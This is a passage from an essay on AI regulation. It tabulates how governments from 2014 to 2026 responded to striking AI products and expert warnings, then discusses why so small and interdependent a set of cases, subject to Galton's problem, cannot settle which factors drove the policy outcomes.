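|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK, 2014–19 | No product like ChatGPT | Yes, mostly from outside AI research | Reports, research money | No |
| China, 2022–23 | Deepfakes, then chatbots | Little influence | Binding rules on content and data | In practice, for public chatbots |
| Italy, March 2023 | ChatGPT | Pause letter just published | Temporary order under privacy law | No |
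| G7, 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes, partly through US pledges | Voluntary code | No |
| European Parliament, 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes, but the bill was older | Duties for foundation models | No |
| UK, 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Yes | Summit, testing institute | No |
| US, 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Yes | Reporting requirement | Some senators endorsed it |
| California, 2024 | Better chatbots | Yes | Legislature passed a bill, governor vetoed it | No |
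| US government, 2025 | Better chatbots | Yes, from a broader coalition | Trump revoked the 2023 order | No |
| US, April–June 2026 | Mythos, GPT-5.5 | Yes, from the companies | Order on voluntary access, then export controls | Not under the order |
| US, July–September 2026 | Hugging Face breach | Yes, from company staff and chiefs | Voluntary accord | No |

Every government that wrote rules specifically for generative or frontier AI could point to a striking product or capability. This fits the view that such a product is necessary, although China's first rules predate ChatGPT. Proposals for licences based on a model's dangerous capabilities appear only where somebody had warned of catastrophe, but warnings rarely led to such proposals. Four of the cases in the table had both a product and prominent warnings from researchers or companies, but ended in a veto, a revocation or a voluntary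 agreement, if the G7's code counts as one.

The table is too small to support more than that. Six possible causes are a striking product, expert warnings, a harmful incident, a sympathetic governing party, organised company opposition and fear of falling behind China. Even if each is simply present or absent, they can combine in 64 ways, and the table has only 11 rows. At least three of them changed in Washington at about the same time between 2023 and 2025, so the table can't show which one mattered. A Democratic governor vetoed the Californian bill and a Republican senator, Josh Hawley, helped write the 2023 licensing plan, so party control, the most obvious candidate, does not fully explain the outcomes.

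The entries also involve judgement. Italy could count as a case without warnings, because the privacy authority gave no sign of having considered them, or as a case with them, because the pause letter was in the newspapers that week.

A more serious weakness is that the cases influenced one another. Statisticians call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in the 1880s to a study that counted neighbouring societies with the same customs as independent evidence. If one society copied another, the two amount to only one observation. The G7's code borrowed from the American pledges, and Wiener's bill used the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order. The Paris summit followed on from the one at Bletchley Park. The failures are connected too, since by Leicht's account the fight over the Californian bill left opponents better prepared for the next one.
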